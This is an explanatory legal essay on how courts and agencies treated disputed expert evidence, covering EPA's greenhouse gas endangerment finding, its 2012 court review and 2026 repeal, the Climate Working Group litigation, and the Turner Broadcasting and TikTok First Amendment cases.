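| IPCC report, 2007 | Most of the warming since the mid-20th century | The rise in greenhouse gas concentrations from human activities |
| EPA's support document, 2009 | The same | The same |
| Endangerment finding, 2009 | The same | The same |
| EPA's fact sheet on the finding | Most of the warming of the last 50 years | Human-induced increases in greenhouse gas emissions |
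| D.C. Circuit's opinion, 2012 | Recently observed climate change | The rise in greenhouse gas emissions from human activities |

In a footnote to the finding, EPA explained that "very likely" meant a probability of 90% to 99%. It also gave numbers for the IPCC's confidence levels, such as about 5 chances in 10 for "medium confidence". These confidence numbers were correct for the IPCC's 2007 report, but the IPCC dropped them in 2010.

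EPA wrote that in June 2009 the U.S. Global Change Research Program had "re-confirmed" the IPCC's conclusion. But elsewhere in the finding, EPA explained that the program's assessment had incorporated the IPCC's findings on what caused the warming, so the assessment was not really separate evidence for the IPCC's conclusion.

EPA had placed a stronger sentence of its own just before the IPCC's, calling the evidence "compelling" that greenhouse gases were the "root cause" of recent climate change. The judges merged the two sentences, writing that the "root cause" was "very likely" the increase in emissions. This attached a probability to a phrase that EPA had used without one.

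The judges also dropped the word "most", which the IPCC had used to allow that other causes might explain some of the warming. Their switch from concentrations to emissions matters less, since human emissions caused the concentrations to rise, and an EPA fact sheet had made the same switch. The lack of a definition of "very likely" is a more practical problem, because someone who read only the opinion would have had to guess what probability it meant, and the volunteers in Budescu's experiments usually guessed too low.

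None of this affected the outcome. The IPCC's judgement of likelihood reached the court largely unchanged because EPA could copy it at each stage. If the IPCC had only recorded disagreement, Jackson would have had to estimate the likelihood herself, and her opponents would have asked what she based it on.

### The arguments in court

Chief Judge David Sentelle and Judges Judith Rogers and David Tatel of the D.C. Circuit heard *Coalition for Responsible Regulation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2012). Sentelle and Tatel had been on opposite sides in 2005, when the same court upheld EPA's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases. This time all three judges voted to uphold the endangerment finding in full, in an unsigned opinion.

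The challengers first argued that EPA should have considered the benefits of activities that emit greenhouse gases and the cost of the rules that would follow. Once EPA regulated vehicles, for instance, the Act would also require permits for hundreds of thousands of small stationary sources, a result EPA itself wanted to avoid. The judges rejected this argument because, as the Supreme Court had said in 2007, policy concerns have no bearing on whether the pollution is dangerous.

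The challengers next claimed that EPA had delegated its judgment to the IPCC and the two American bodies. They cited a case in which the same court had stopped the Federal Communications Commission from letting state officials make decisions that Congress had assigned to the commission. The judges called the argument "little more than a semantic trick". EPA had sought out existing evidence and used it to reach a decision, as anyone making a science-based judgment must. It did not have to "re-prove the existence of the atom" each time it considered a scientific question.

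The judges also noted that EPA had examined how the assessments were produced, what they contained and how much consensus lay behind them, and had then considered the public's comments. This is the more persuasive part of their answer, because it shows how an agency can rely on outside assessments without delegating its decision. The challengers would have had a much better argument if Jackson had treated the IPCC's view that greenhouse gases were dangerous as settling the matter. The state officials in the earlier case had made the legal decision, whereas the IPCC had never been asked to apply the Clean Air Act.

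Industry groups accepted much of the evidence but argued that it was too uncertain to support the finding. The judges summarised three lines of evidence that humans had caused the warming.

The first line of evidence was basic physics. The sun and volcanoes on their own would probably have cooled the planet over the previous half-century, yet it had warmed. The lowest layer of the atmosphere had warmed while the layer above it had cooled, the pattern scientists expect from greenhouse gases. The judges took these points from EPA's volume of responses to comments on attribution.

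The second was the history of the climate. Scientists had high confidence that recent decades were warmer than any comparable period in the previous four centuries, but much less confidence in comparisons going back to the year 900. The third came from climate models, which could reproduce the observed warming only when researchers included human emissions.

The judges did not claim that this removed all doubt. They relied on *Ethyl*, quoting Wright's remark that "awaiting certainty will often allow for only reactive, not preventive, regulation". They also reasoned from the Supreme Court's 2007 test that if "some residual uncertainty" did not excuse EPA from acting, the agency could act despite it. They thought the challengers had shown no more than residual uncertainty.

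Texas argued that EPA should have specified how high concentrations must be, or how fast the climate must change, before the public is in danger. Without such a number, it said, the finding was only a "subjective conviction". The judges replied that the Act does not require a number, and that danger depends on both the probability and the severity of harm. EPA had also won an earlier case over lead without finding a safe level.

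Texas had a point, because a numerical threshold would have made the finding easier to test. Without one, an official can always say that the evidence is sufficient. But many of the effects Jackson considered vary by region and worsen gradually, so any single threshold would have been somewhat arbitrary, and a court might have struck it down for that reason.

### Errors, emails and peer review

In November 2009, a few weeks before Jackson signed the finding, somebody released a large collection of emails from the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia in England. The unit helps maintain one of the main records of global temperature, and some of its scientists had worked on the IPCC's 2007 report. Over the following months critics also found mistakes in the report. EPA received ten petitions to reconsider the finding.

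The Clean Air Act requires EPA to reopen a rule if someone raises an objection that is "of central relevance to the outcome" and that they could not have raised during the comment period. EPA considers an objection centrally relevant only if it provides substantial support for changing the rule. EPA (2010) denied all ten petitions and published about 360 pages of responses. It found that the petitioners had taken the emails out of context, and noted that four inquiries in Britain and the United States had found no scientific misconduct. EPA did agree that researchers should make their data easier to obtain.

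In one of the most damaging emails, from 2004, Phil Jones, the unit's director, told a colleague that he would keep two papers he disliked out of the next IPCC report, even if that meant redefining peer review. It is hard to find an innocent context for this. But the finished report cited both papers, so either Jones did not mean it or the IPCC's other authors and reviewers stopped him.

EPA confirmed two factual errors in the IPCC report and called them "tangential and minor". The IPCC had overstated how much of the Netherlands lies below sea level. It had also said that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035, a claim it took from a report by the environmental group WWF and later withdrew.

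The states challenged EPA's refusal to reconsider the finding, and the D.C. Circuit rejected their argument for three main reasons. The IPCC had relied on around 18,000 peer-reviewed studies, its rules openly allowed some sources that were not peer-reviewed, and EPA had not relied on either of the mistakes. The states also cited a new study that they thought contradicted forecasts of more violent storms, but it dealt only with past storms. The judges reported EPA's conclusions about the emails without analysing any of them.

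The judges' figure of 18,000 peer-reviewed studies may be too high. In 2010 volunteers led by Donna Laframboise, a Canadian journalist and critic of the IPCC, counted 18,531 references in the report and classed 5,587 of them as not peer-reviewed. If they were right, the judges gave roughly the total number of references, and only about 13,000 were peer-reviewed. That is still a very large body of research, and the correction would not have changed the result. A large number of sources also does not show that the IPCC interpreted them correctly.

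The court's point about relevance is stronger. Both errors were in the volume on the effects of climate change, while the sentence about the cause of the warming came from the volume on physical science. A wrong date for the glaciers gives little reason to doubt the physics, but somewhat more reason to check the IPCC's other claims about impacts, on which Jackson also relied.

EPA went too far when it argued that finding so few mistakes in almost 3,000 pages showed the IPCC's review to be "highly effective and very robust". An independent review of the IPCC in 2010 found that reviewers had questioned the claim about the glaciers, but the authors had not dealt with their comments properly, so the error stayed in the report.

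Other critics focused more on what the assessments left out. *Scientific Shortcomings*, which an energy-policy website posted in 2015, criticised the proposed finding and argued that the IPCC and the American assessments had ignored or unfairly dismissed relevant studies. It also said that none of them mentioned publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish studies that find an effect more readily than studies that find none. If journals had rejected many studies that found no harm from warming, an assessment of the published research would overstate the harm.

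Publication bias is a problem in many fields, and peer review of an assessment does not correct it, because reviewers see the same published studies that the assessment draws on. The objection is stronger against claims about particular effects, such as the spread of a disease, than against the claim that greenhouse gases warm the planet, which also rests on physics and direct measurement. To win in court, the critics would have needed to show that publication bias changed a conclusion EPA relied on.

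EPA's own Inspector General raised a different problem in September 2011, after Senator James Inhofe, a prominent opponent of the finding, asked for an investigation. The Inspector General concluded that EPA had met the legal requirements for making the rule and had generally followed its guidance on the quality of information, but did not examine whether the science was right. However, the Inspector General considered the support document a "highly influential scientific assessment", for which White House rules required an especially strict and open peer review. Twelve federal scientists had reviewed the document, but EPA had not published the results, and one of the twelve worked for EPA.

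EPA answered that the support document was not an assessment because it only summarised assessments that other experts had already reviewed. The White House budget office, which wrote the rules, considered that a reasonable reading. EPA was probably right on the technical point. But a summary can introduce errors that were not in the original, and EPA could easily have avoided the criticism by publishing the reviews and choosing a different twelfth reviewer.

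The judges did not mention the Inspector General's report, which came out almost two years after the finding and so was not part of the administrative record. They addressed a related complaint, that EPA had failed to submit the finding to its Science Advisory Board, a panel of outside experts. They doubted that EPA was required to do so, and found that the challengers had not shown that the board's advice would probably have changed the finding significantly.

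In December 2012 the full court refused the challengers' request to rehear the case, in an order also titled *Coalition for Responsible Reg v. EPA* (2012), with two of the eight judges dissenting. Judge Janice Rogers Brown argued that Congress had written the Clean Air Act to protect people from breathing poisoned air, not from floods and heatwaves, but accepted that the Supreme Court's 2007 decision bound her on vehicles. Judge Brett Kavanaugh, now a Supreme Court justice, objected to the permit requirements for stationary sources. Neither dissent was based on the quality of the IPCC's peer review. The Supreme Court later agreed to hear only the dispute about permits and left the finding in place.

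### What deference contributed

The judges said they owed EPA "an extreme degree of deference" when it evaluated scientific data within its expertise. They would presume its decision was valid if it had a rational basis, and would not reweigh the evidence. The opinion therefore supports the IPCC less strongly than people sometimes suppose, because the D.C. Circuit held that a reasonable agency could believe the assessments but did not hold that they were correct.

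EPA would probably have won on the cause of the warming even under a stricter test, because it had three lines of evidence and a stated probability of at least 90%. Deference mattered more where Jackson had to combine many uncertain effects into one judgement. A judge deciding afresh might have weighed allergies, crop yields and deaths from cold differently, and the assessments would not have shown that either the judge or Jackson was wrong.

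In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, under which judges had accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. But Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the law governing federal agencies still requires judges to review an agency's findings of fact and policy choices deferentially. So *Loper Bright* does not weaken the deference that EPA received on the science.

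The overruling of *Chevron* could affect *Ethyl*, the older lead case, because the judges said they owed great deference to EPA's interpretation of "will endanger". But they also concluded that this interpretation was correct, and Congress endorsed it a year later. The 2012 opinion is even less likely to be affected, since the judges found the Act's meaning clear and did not need *Chevron* to rule for EPA on the endangerment finding.

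The line between fact and law is not always clear. Whether greenhouse gases have warmed the planet is a question of fact, and whether "air pollution" includes a gas that causes harm by changing the climate is a question of law. Whether an official may ignore adaptation when judging danger depends on what Congress meant by "endanger", though it looks like a question of science. An agency that changes its reading of the science can still ask for deference if it explains why, but judges will decide for themselves whether a new reading of the statute is right.

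## The 2026 repeal of the endangerment finding

The endangerment finding stood for sixteen years. In August 2025 EPA proposed to repeal it, arguing that the Clean Air Act had never authorised it and that the science no longer supported it. Other scientists then disputed the main report behind the scientific argument, and a federal judge ruled that the group that wrote the report had broken the law on government advisory committees. EPA dropped the scientific argument before completing the repeal in February 2026.

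### The Climate Working Group

President Trump told EPA on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, to advise whether the finding was legal and still applicable. According to EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026), Administrator Lee Zeldin recommended in February that the agency reconsider the finding and announced in March that it would.

Energy Secretary Chris Wright separately recruited five outside experts, who became the Climate Working Group. John Christy and Roy Spencer are known for their satellite record of global temperature, Judith Curry is a climatologist, Steven Koonin is a physicist and Ross McKitrick is an economist. All five had publicly criticised mainstream climate assessments. They finished a draft on 27 May, more than two months after EPA had announced that it would reconsider the finding. Their final report, *A Critical Review of Impacts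 of Greenhouse Gas Emissions on the U.S. Climate*, is dated 23 July.

The group accepted that carbon dioxide warms the planet but argued that the IPCC and others had exaggerated the expected warming and the harm it would do. It also argued that American policy could have only an undetectably small direct effect on the climate.

One of their main targets was climate sensitivity, the warming expected from a doubling of carbon dioxide. They wrote that climate models offered little guidance because the models' estimates ranged from 1.8 to 5.7°C, and that estimates from observed data were lower. The models' estimates do vary that widely, but the IPCC had addressed both points in 2021. It stopped counting the models' sensitivity as separate evidence and explained why recent observations gave low values.

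The group also objected that researchers often relied on scenarios with implausibly high future emissions, a fair criticism that some mainstream climate scientists had also made. One of them, Zeke Hausfather, nevertheless complained about how the group had used his work. His study had shown that past models predicted global warming well, but the group used a single figure from its supplementary material to cast doubt on models.

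The group wrote that most types of extreme weather in the United States showed no long-term trend, and named hurricanes, tornadoes, floods and droughts. The IPCC had low confidence in long-term trends in hurricane frequency, but considered it virtually certain that heatwaves had become more frequent and intense over most land areas since the 1950s. An American heatwave record that begins in the 1930s shows less of a trend, because the summers of that decade were exceptionally hot.

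The dispute over sea level was similar. The group found no obvious acceleration in the combined measurements from American tide gauges. The IPCC had reported that global sea level rose by 1.3 mm a year for most of the 20th century and by 3.7 mm a year between 2006 and 2018. Sinking land and local currents make coastal records harder to interpret, so the global figure is better evidence of whether greenhouse gases are making the sea rise faster.

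### The scientists' replies

More than 85 scientists, organised by Andrew Dessler of Texas A&M University and Robert Kopp of Rutgers, submitted a reply of over 400 pages. They accused the group of citing research selectively and misrepresenting some of it. Career scientists at the Energy Department had also criticised the report, according to E&E News' *EPA yanks attacks on climate science from endangerment repeal*.

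The National Academies began a review in August 2025, without a request from the government, and published it on 17 September, five days before EPA stopped taking comments. The committee concluded that the science linking emissions to public harm had become stronger since 2009, according to E&E News' *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback*. It cited longer records, better methods for identifying the causes of change, and increases in extreme heat, very heavy one-day rainfall and wildfire severity.

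The Academies' report can also be criticized, because the committee worked quickly and timed the report to influence a government decision, much as the Climate Working Group had. But the Academies have established procedures for appointing committees and for outside review, and the committee's conclusions matched those of earlier assessments that were not written for this dispute.

The working group's members had held their dissenting views for years, and some of their criticisms were reasonable, but the way they were selected was misleading. When an official picks five dissenters to write a review, the result looks like a scientific assessment, but readers can't tell from it how many scientists agree or how the others would reply. By contrast, Richard Lindzen and James Hansen had to agree on a text when they served on the National Research Council's 2001 committee.

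The International AI Safety Report consulted both camps on loss of control, so the disagreement it records is probably real. But a company or government could commission a report from one camp alone, and a judge would find little in the International AI Safety Report to show how representative the commissioned report was.

### Environmental Defense Fund v. Wright

The Environmental Defense Fund (2025) and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued Wright, the Energy Department and EPA on 12 August 2025. They relied on the Federal Advisory Committee Act, a 1972 law that generally requires outside groups advising the federal government to hold open meetings, make their records public and have a fair balance of viewpoints. The plaintiffs alleged that the government had kept the Climate Working Group secret for months and had chosen every member for scepticism about climate science.

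The government argued that the law did not apply. The law exempts people who merely exchange facts or information with officials, but Judge William Young of the federal district court in Massachusetts ruled in September that the group was not exempt. But he refused an immediate injunction because the plaintiffs had not shown that withholding the records would harm them irreparably, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program.

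In December he ordered the Energy Department to release the records. In January 2026 he also required it to name the federal employees who had reviewed the group's report, according to *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright* in the Climate Litigation Database. In *Ranking Member Lofgren Condemns Climate Working Group Sham* (2026), Democrats on the House Science Committee said the documents contained countless examples of ideological bias and a lack of rigour. That is a partisan reading, but without the lawsuit outsiders would have had few documents to check it against.

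Young entered judgment on 30 January 2026. He declared that the working group had been a federal advisory committee and that violations of the rules on open meetings, open records and balance were "established as a matter of law", according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *Court Rules Trump Administration's Secret "Climate Working Group" Violated Federal Law* (2026). He accepted that the government had repaired the harm over the records by disclosing them. He dismissed EPA from the case because he found "no persuasive evidence" that anyone outside the Energy Department had broken the law.

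The Federal Advisory Committee Act let Young deal with a one-sided assessment by examining how officials had assembled it, without deciding whether the group was right about hurricanes or climate sensitivity. Judges can examine that process much more easily than they can evaluate climate models. But the act covers only groups that advise the federal government, so a state legislature could appoint a one-sided panel on AI without violating it.

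### How EPA dropped the science

EPA's August 2025 proposal included the scientific argument as an alternative in case the legal arguments failed. It drew heavily on the working group's May draft, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Regulatory Reset*. EPA suggested that Zeldin could make a new finding that the scientific record did not support the old one. It claimed that data from 2009 to 2024 showed that many of the predictions behind the old finding had been too pessimistic.

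EPA received about 572,000 written comments and heard more than 600 speakers at four days of hearings. It abandoned the scientific alternative in the final rule, published on 18 February 2026. The agency mentioned "concerns raised by some commenters" about the working group's draft and said it was not relying on either version of the report for any part of its decision.

The rule still discusses the science at length. EPA describes what commenters on each side believe about models, extreme weather and the effects of warming, without choosing between them. It acknowledges that the IPCC and the National Academies support the 2009 conclusions, but adds that other analyses put more emphasis on the limits of models, and says that it "does not endorse or reject any particular assessment".

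That passage in a government document records a disagreement but gives little indication of how many scientists hold each view or how good their evidence is. Someone who read nothing else might think experts were evenly divided. EPA also wrote that Zeldin "continues to harbor concerns" about the 2009 analysis, but it made no finding on this that anyone could challenge in court.

EPA still made scientific claims in the repeal. It wrote in the introduction that greenhouse gas concentrations had kept rising without causing as much harm in the United States as the 2009 finding had anticipated. The National Academies had recently reached a very different conclusion about the harm to people and property that had already happened. EPA described their 2025 report as not pertinent to the repeal, because its grounds were "legal in nature".

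By relying on other grounds, EPA could avoid defending the scientific argument. To defend it under the Supreme Court's 2007 decision, EPA would have had to explain why the evidence was insufficient when the National Academies had called it stronger than in 2009.

### The legal grounds

For its first ground, EPA now reads "air pollution" to mean pollution that threatens people through local or regional exposure, such as smog or soot. On this reading, the provision on vehicles does not cover a gas that spreads around the world and causes harm by changing the climate, however dangerous it is. Judge Janice Rogers Brown made a similar argument in her 2012 dissent.

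EPA argues that the 2007 decision allows its reading. The justices held that greenhouse gases fit the Act's broad definition of an "air pollutant" but did not rule that the gases are "air pollution" that endangers the public. EPA also argues that officials in 2009 were wrong to decide whether the gases were dangerous before considering what standards would follow, and to treat the danger from worldwide emissions separately from the contribution of American vehicles.

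Commenters who opposed the repeal replied that the Supreme Court had already settled the agency's authority. Their argument is strong because the justices told EPA to regulate greenhouse gases if it found them dangerous, which would make little sense if no such finding could justify regulation. The D.C. Circuit also upheld the endangerment finding in 2012 and thought the Act's meaning was clear.

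The second ground is the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of great economic and political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court used it to reject an EPA plan for moving electricity generation away from coal. EPA argues that its vehicle standards similarly pushed manufacturers towards electric cars. Opponents answered that Congress had known about the 2007 decision for nearly twenty years without reversing it, and that abruptly ending the programme was itself a major step. EPA replied that it claims no new power by repealing a rule.

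Both grounds make the assessments almost irrelevant. EPA wrote that it lacks authority "irrespective of how ongoing scientific debates are ultimately resolved", so its conclusion would be the same even if the IPCC were certain that greenhouse gases will cause a catastrophe.

With this strategy, EPA can expect little deference on its legal arguments under *Loper Bright*, whereas it could have asked for considerable deference on the science. However, the strategy could make the repeal harder to reverse. A later administration could revise a finding about the science, but if the courts agree that the Act does not cover climate change, only Congress could restore the power to regulate, as the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program points out.

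### Whether "no material impact" is a scientific claim

EPA's third ground is that vehicle standards are futile because they would barely affect the climate. To support this, EPA modelled what would happen if every American car and truck on the road stopped emitting greenhouse gases.

It estimated the vehicles' emissions, put them into a simplified climate model called FaIR, and then used the resulting temperatures in another model to estimate sea level. It compared the results with a scenario in which the world is 2.66°C warmer in 2100 than before industrialisation.

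| Measure | Projected rise, 2027–2100 | Part due to American vehicles | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide concentration | 113.3 parts per million | 7.4 parts per million | 7% |
| Global temperature | 1.28°C | 0.037°C | 3% |
| Global sea level | 69.5 cm | 1.4 cm | 2% |

Actual standards would achieve less, because they apply only to new vehicles and do not eliminate emissions. To estimate their effect roughly, EPA halved the figures, to 0.019°C and 0.7 cm by 2100. It called this about 1% of the projected change and therefore too small for the law to take into account. The temperature figure is closer to 1.5% of the warming expected after 2027, but about 0.7% of all warming since before industrialisation.

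EPA describes its conclusion as a legal one "drawn from modeling". The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Eliminating the Foundation* (2026) argues that the repeal still rests on the scientific conclusion that vehicle emissions are too small to matter. Both descriptions are partly right, because EPA's argument includes a scientific step, a judgement about harm and a legal step.

The temperature estimate is plainly scientific and the least controversial part. EPA reports that commenters who ran their own models got similar results. But the estimate depends on the kind of work EPA declined to endorse. FaIR's uncertainty ranges draw on the IPCC's, and EPA defended the model by citing a 2017 report in which the National Academies approved of its use. EPA says it assumed the models were valid only for the sake of argument.

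That assumption makes the argument harder to attack. EPA can tell mainstream scientists that it used their own methods, and if the sceptics are right that models exaggerate warming, vehicles affect the climate even less than EPA calculated. The argument is weakest if the climate responds more strongly than expected. At the upper end of EPA's 95% range, American vehicles would account for 4.8 cm of sea-level rise by 2100, more than three times the central estimate.

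EPA then concluded that such changes would not materially affect anyone's health or welfare. It used temperature and sea level as "imperfect proxies" rather than estimating deaths, flooded homes or lost crops. It also noted that global temperature had varied by 0.14°C between 2016 and 2025, almost four times the effect of eliminating vehicle emissions.

This comparison shows that the effect would be hard to detect, but it could still be harmful. Suppose the projected warming would cause a million deaths, and deaths rise in proportion to temperature. A 3% share of the warming would then cause 30,000 deaths, although nobody could detect that share in the global temperature record. These numbers are invented, but an agency would need real estimates of this kind to show that the effect on health was trivial. Under *Ethyl*, the case about lead in gasoline, severity counts as well as probability,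 so a small share of a very large harm can still be serious.

The legal question is whether the Act requires EPA to ignore small improvements. EPA argues that emissions do not "contribute" to a danger if removing them would make no material difference. In 2009 EPA rejected a similar test as unworkable because the agency would have had to predict the results of several future rules. It also reasoned that every source of a global problem looks small by itself, so each must do its part.

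Chief Justice Roberts made a related argument in his 2007 dissent, but the majority considered it enough that vehicle rules would slow the growth in emissions. The majority was discussing standing, so its reasoning does not strictly decide what "contribute" means, but it counts somewhat against EPA's position.

EPA's best argument here is that the standards would cost trillions of dollars, and that no reasonable agency would impose such a burden for a change of a few hundredths of a degree. A legislator could find that persuasive without doubting any of the science. But whether the benefits justify the cost is the kind of policy concern the Supreme Court ruled out in 2007. EPA tries to avoid this problem by also arguing that futility is a separate reason to repeal the vehicle standards, even if the finding was lawful.

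### The cases in the D.C. Circuit

Seventeen health and environmental organisations challenged the repeal on the day EPA published it. Eighteen young people sued the same day, claiming that the repeal violated their constitutional rights and religious freedom. A trade association for electric transport, a labour union and several Native American tribes sued later. In March, Massachusetts sued with 24 other states and territories, the District of Columbia and 12 local governments, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *American Public Health Association v. EPA*. The court is hearing the cases together. West Virginia, 24 other states and the American Petroleum Institute asked to join them, according to the docket published with Martire (2026), in *American Public Health Association v. EPA*.

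Many of the challengers first objected to EPA's procedure. An agency must give the public a chance to comment on the important evidence behind a rule, and the final version must be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal. The challengers say EPA's original futility argument relied on the Climate Working Group's draft, and that EPA replaced the draft with its own modelling after comments had closed. In April they petitioned EPA to reconsider the rule and allow comments on the new analysis.

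EPA wrote in the final rule that it had asked for comments on futility and ran the models to evaluate them. That is a reasonable defence, since a rule that responds to comments will often contain something new. But the challengers never had the chance to examine the agency's inputs and assumptions, which matter because this ground consists largely of modelling. Winning this point alone would not restore the finding, because EPA says each of its grounds is sufficient on its own.

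The litigation has moved slowly. On 22 April the court set deadlines for preliminary motions and said it would not ask for proposals on a briefing schedule until it had resolved those motions (Menton, 2026, *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update*, quoting the order). On 20 May the young people asked the judges to suspend the repeal while the case continued. On 29 July many of the other challengers asked for a 30-day pause so that EPA could redo its futility analysis.

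The repeal took effect on 20 April. By mid-August the court had decided neither request and had set no timetable for briefs on the main issues, according to Watts Up With That?'s *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026). That blog and Menton both support the repeal and accuse the challengers of stalling. Even if the court had set a timetable soon afterwards, the parties would have needed months to write briefs and prepare for argument, so a final ruling by December 2026 was unlikely.

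The D.C. Circuit has to follow the Supreme Court's 2007 decision, so EPA's better chance is probably in the Supreme Court, where none of the five justices in the 2007 majority still sits. If EPA loses on its legal grounds, it could try the scientific argument again. It would have to respond to the National Academies and find a new basis for the argument, because it has disowned the Climate Working Group's report.

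If EPA wins, the scientific dispute may move to other courts. The states lost *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* because Congress had given the job of limiting emissions to EPA. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program thinks that a narrow reading of the agency's powers could allow lawsuits like that one. Trial judges would then have to weigh rival experts' evidence on climate change themselves, with no agency to defer to.

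## Turner Broadcasting and TikTok: laws passed on disputed predictions

Unlike an agency, which must satisfy both a statute and a court when it regulates on uncertain science, a legislature has to satisfy only the Constitution, and most laws need almost no evidence to do so. If a law burdens speech, judges examine the prediction behind it more closely. In two rounds of litigation over cable television, the Supreme Court established how closely courts should examine such predictions, and it applied the same approach to TikTok in 2025.

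### What an ordinary law needs

A dispute about apartment buildings shows how little rational-basis review requires. Some companies supplied television to several buildings from a shared satellite dish. Federal law required them to get a local franchise only if the buildings they wired together had different owners. The companies called this distinction irrational.

In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), the Supreme Court upheld the distinction because the justices could think of two possible reasons for it, either of which was enough. They held that a legislature's choice "may be based on rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data". Nobody had to show that Congress had either reason in mind, or that the reason was correct.

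Disagreement among experts hardly matters under this test. A legislature could adopt a rule even if only two economists in a hundred thought it would help consumers, or if no economist had studied it.

### Congress's prediction about local television

A year later the Court demanded far more in *Turner*, because that law affected what cable companies could show. About 60% of American households had cable by 1992, and the rest relied on antennas. Local stations broadcast for free and made their money from advertising, so they needed viewers. A cable company usually had a monopoly in its area and controlled which channels its subscribers received.

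Congress expected cable companies to drop local stations because the stations competed with them for advertising and with cable channels that some of the companies owned. A station that lost its cable audience would lose advertisers, and might then cut programmes or close, leaving households without cable with less to watch. To prevent this, Congress required all but the smallest cable systems to reserve some channels for local stations.

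When Congress acted, cable companies had dropped or refused some stations, but local broadcasting had not collapsed. Congress found a "substantial likelihood" that companies would drop more stations, and predicted that the survival of free local television would be "seriously jeopardized".

In 1994 five justices agreed that the law did not favour any particular message and was therefore subject to intermediate scrutiny, but they disagreed on the result. Justice Kennedy and three others wanted more evidence, while Justice Stevens would have upheld the law. The other four justices would have struck it down. Stevens voted with Kennedy to send the case back, because otherwise no outcome would have had five votes.

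### The substantial-evidence test

Kennedy's opinions in the two rounds set out what a government must show to defend a law of this kind:

1. The harm it fears is "real, not merely conjectural".
2. The legislature drew reasonable inferences from substantial evidence when it predicted the harm.
3. The law will reduce the harm in a direct and material way.
4. The law does not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

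Judges do not decide whether the prediction is right. Kennedy explained that lawmakers often have to forecast events for which "complete empirical support may be unavailable", and that courts owe their predictions substantial deference. He added that the predictions were still subject to "meaningful judicial review".

Suppose one economist predicts that a hundred stations will close without the law, another predicts that five will, and both have defensible data. A judge who finds the second economist more convincing must still accept the prediction of serious harm if Congress could reasonably have believed the first. But if the first economist had no data, the judge could reject the prediction even if it later came true.

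In 1994 Kennedy thought the government still had to prove that cable companies would refuse to carry significant numbers of stations and that those stations would then fail or deteriorate badly. The main survey, which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sponsored in 1988, did not show when cable companies had dropped stations or whether they had later restored them. The record also contained too little evidence of financial harm to broadcasters. Kennedy also wanted to know how many cable channels the local stations would displace, how much spare capacity the cable companies had, and whether a milder law would work.

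### The conflicting evidence in 1997

In *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC*, the lower court considered the material Congress had compiled, which ran to more than 18,000 pages according to Pliska (1998), and new evidence from experts on both sides. It upheld the law without a trial, with one judge dissenting. The Supreme Court agreed in March 1997 by five votes to four.

Justice Sandra Day O'Connor (1997) wrote the dissent in *Turner Broadcasting System, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission*, and went through the evidence in detail.

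| Question | Evidence for the law | Evidence against the law |
|---|---|---|
| Were many stations missing from cable? | The typical independent commercial station was missing from systems serving 47% of cable subscribers in its market | The typical subscriber's system carried the local stations that accounted for 97% of viewing in homes without cable |
| Did the missing stations matter? | Some were more popular with cable viewers than the channels that replaced them | Federal Trade Commission staff found that most were distant stations duplicating a network, or local stations with few viewers |
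| Did cable companies have a reason to drop stations? | Witnesses told Congress that companies favoured channels they owned and wanted the stations' advertising | Advertising brought in only 1% to 5% of revenue at most large cable systems, and another rule already limited how many of their own channels they could carry |
| Would the law help? | A station's survival depended heavily on cable carriage | About two-thirds of the drops existing in mid-1992, weighted by subscribers, remained in mid-1994, 19 months after the rules took effect |

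Two federal agencies had thus reached different conclusions, and each side's experts had criticised the other's methods. Nobody had produced an independent assessment that graded the evidence as the IPCC does.

Kennedy did not try to settle these disputes. According to Pliska, the majority accepted that some evidence showed broadcasting was still growing, but thought Congress could still reasonably conclude that cable's expansion was harming it. The justices were "not at liberty" to replace a legislature's reasonable conclusion with their own. They also rejected several milder alternatives, including one that would have protected only stations with a minimum number of viewers.

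O'Connor agreed that judges should defer to Congress's predictions, but believed they also have an independent duty to check whether its findings are reasonable. Her best argument was that the majority had counted missing stations without considering who watched them. Congress said it wanted to protect households without cable, but the 97% figure suggested that those households would lose little.

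The majority's answer was reasonable but didn't fully address her point. A small station might need its cable audience to stay in business, even if few people watched it with an antenna. Congress could decide that small stations were worth keeping, but that is a policy judgment. More data on cable channels could not resolve the two sides' disagreement about what harm Congress was trying to prevent.

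Even the five justices in the majority disagreed about the harm. Justice Stephen Breyer, who had joined the Court since the 1994 decision, provided the fifth vote. He relied on the value of a wide range of free programmes, not on the claim that cable companies would compete unfairly, and acknowledged that the law came at a "serious First Amendment price". The additional fact-finding satisfied the justices who had asked for it and were still on the Court, but O'Connor and the three other justices who would have struck the law down in 1994 voted the same way in 1997.

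Pliska argues that the Court lowered its standard between the two *Turner* decisions. In 1994 it wanted proof that the threat to broadcasters was real, but in 1997 it asked only whether Congress's conclusion was reasonable. He thinks so much deference makes intermediate scrutiny resemble the most lenient kind of review, but that overstates the similarity. In *Beach Communications* the justices required no evidence and supplied the reasons themselves, whereas the government nearly lost *Turner* for lack of evidence and had to defend its studies against a well-prepared opponent.

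### TikTok

Congress acted on a different kind of prediction in 2024, when it required the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American operations or have the app effectively banned. The government feared that China would obtain the personal data of TikTok's more than 170 million American users and use it to track federal employees, blackmail people and spy on companies.

In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law, a week after hearing argument and two days before the law took effect. The Court assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied, and used intermediate scrutiny because the concern about data was unrelated to the videos' content.

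TikTok did not seriously dispute how much data it collected or what China could do with it. It argued that China was unlikely to demand the data because China had better ways of getting such information. The justices answered with Kennedy's passage about predictions, which came from a part of his 1994 opinion that only four justices had supported. They noted that Chinese law requires companies to assist the country's intelligence work, and that China had spent years building databases on Americans. They did not use the classified evidence the government had submitted.

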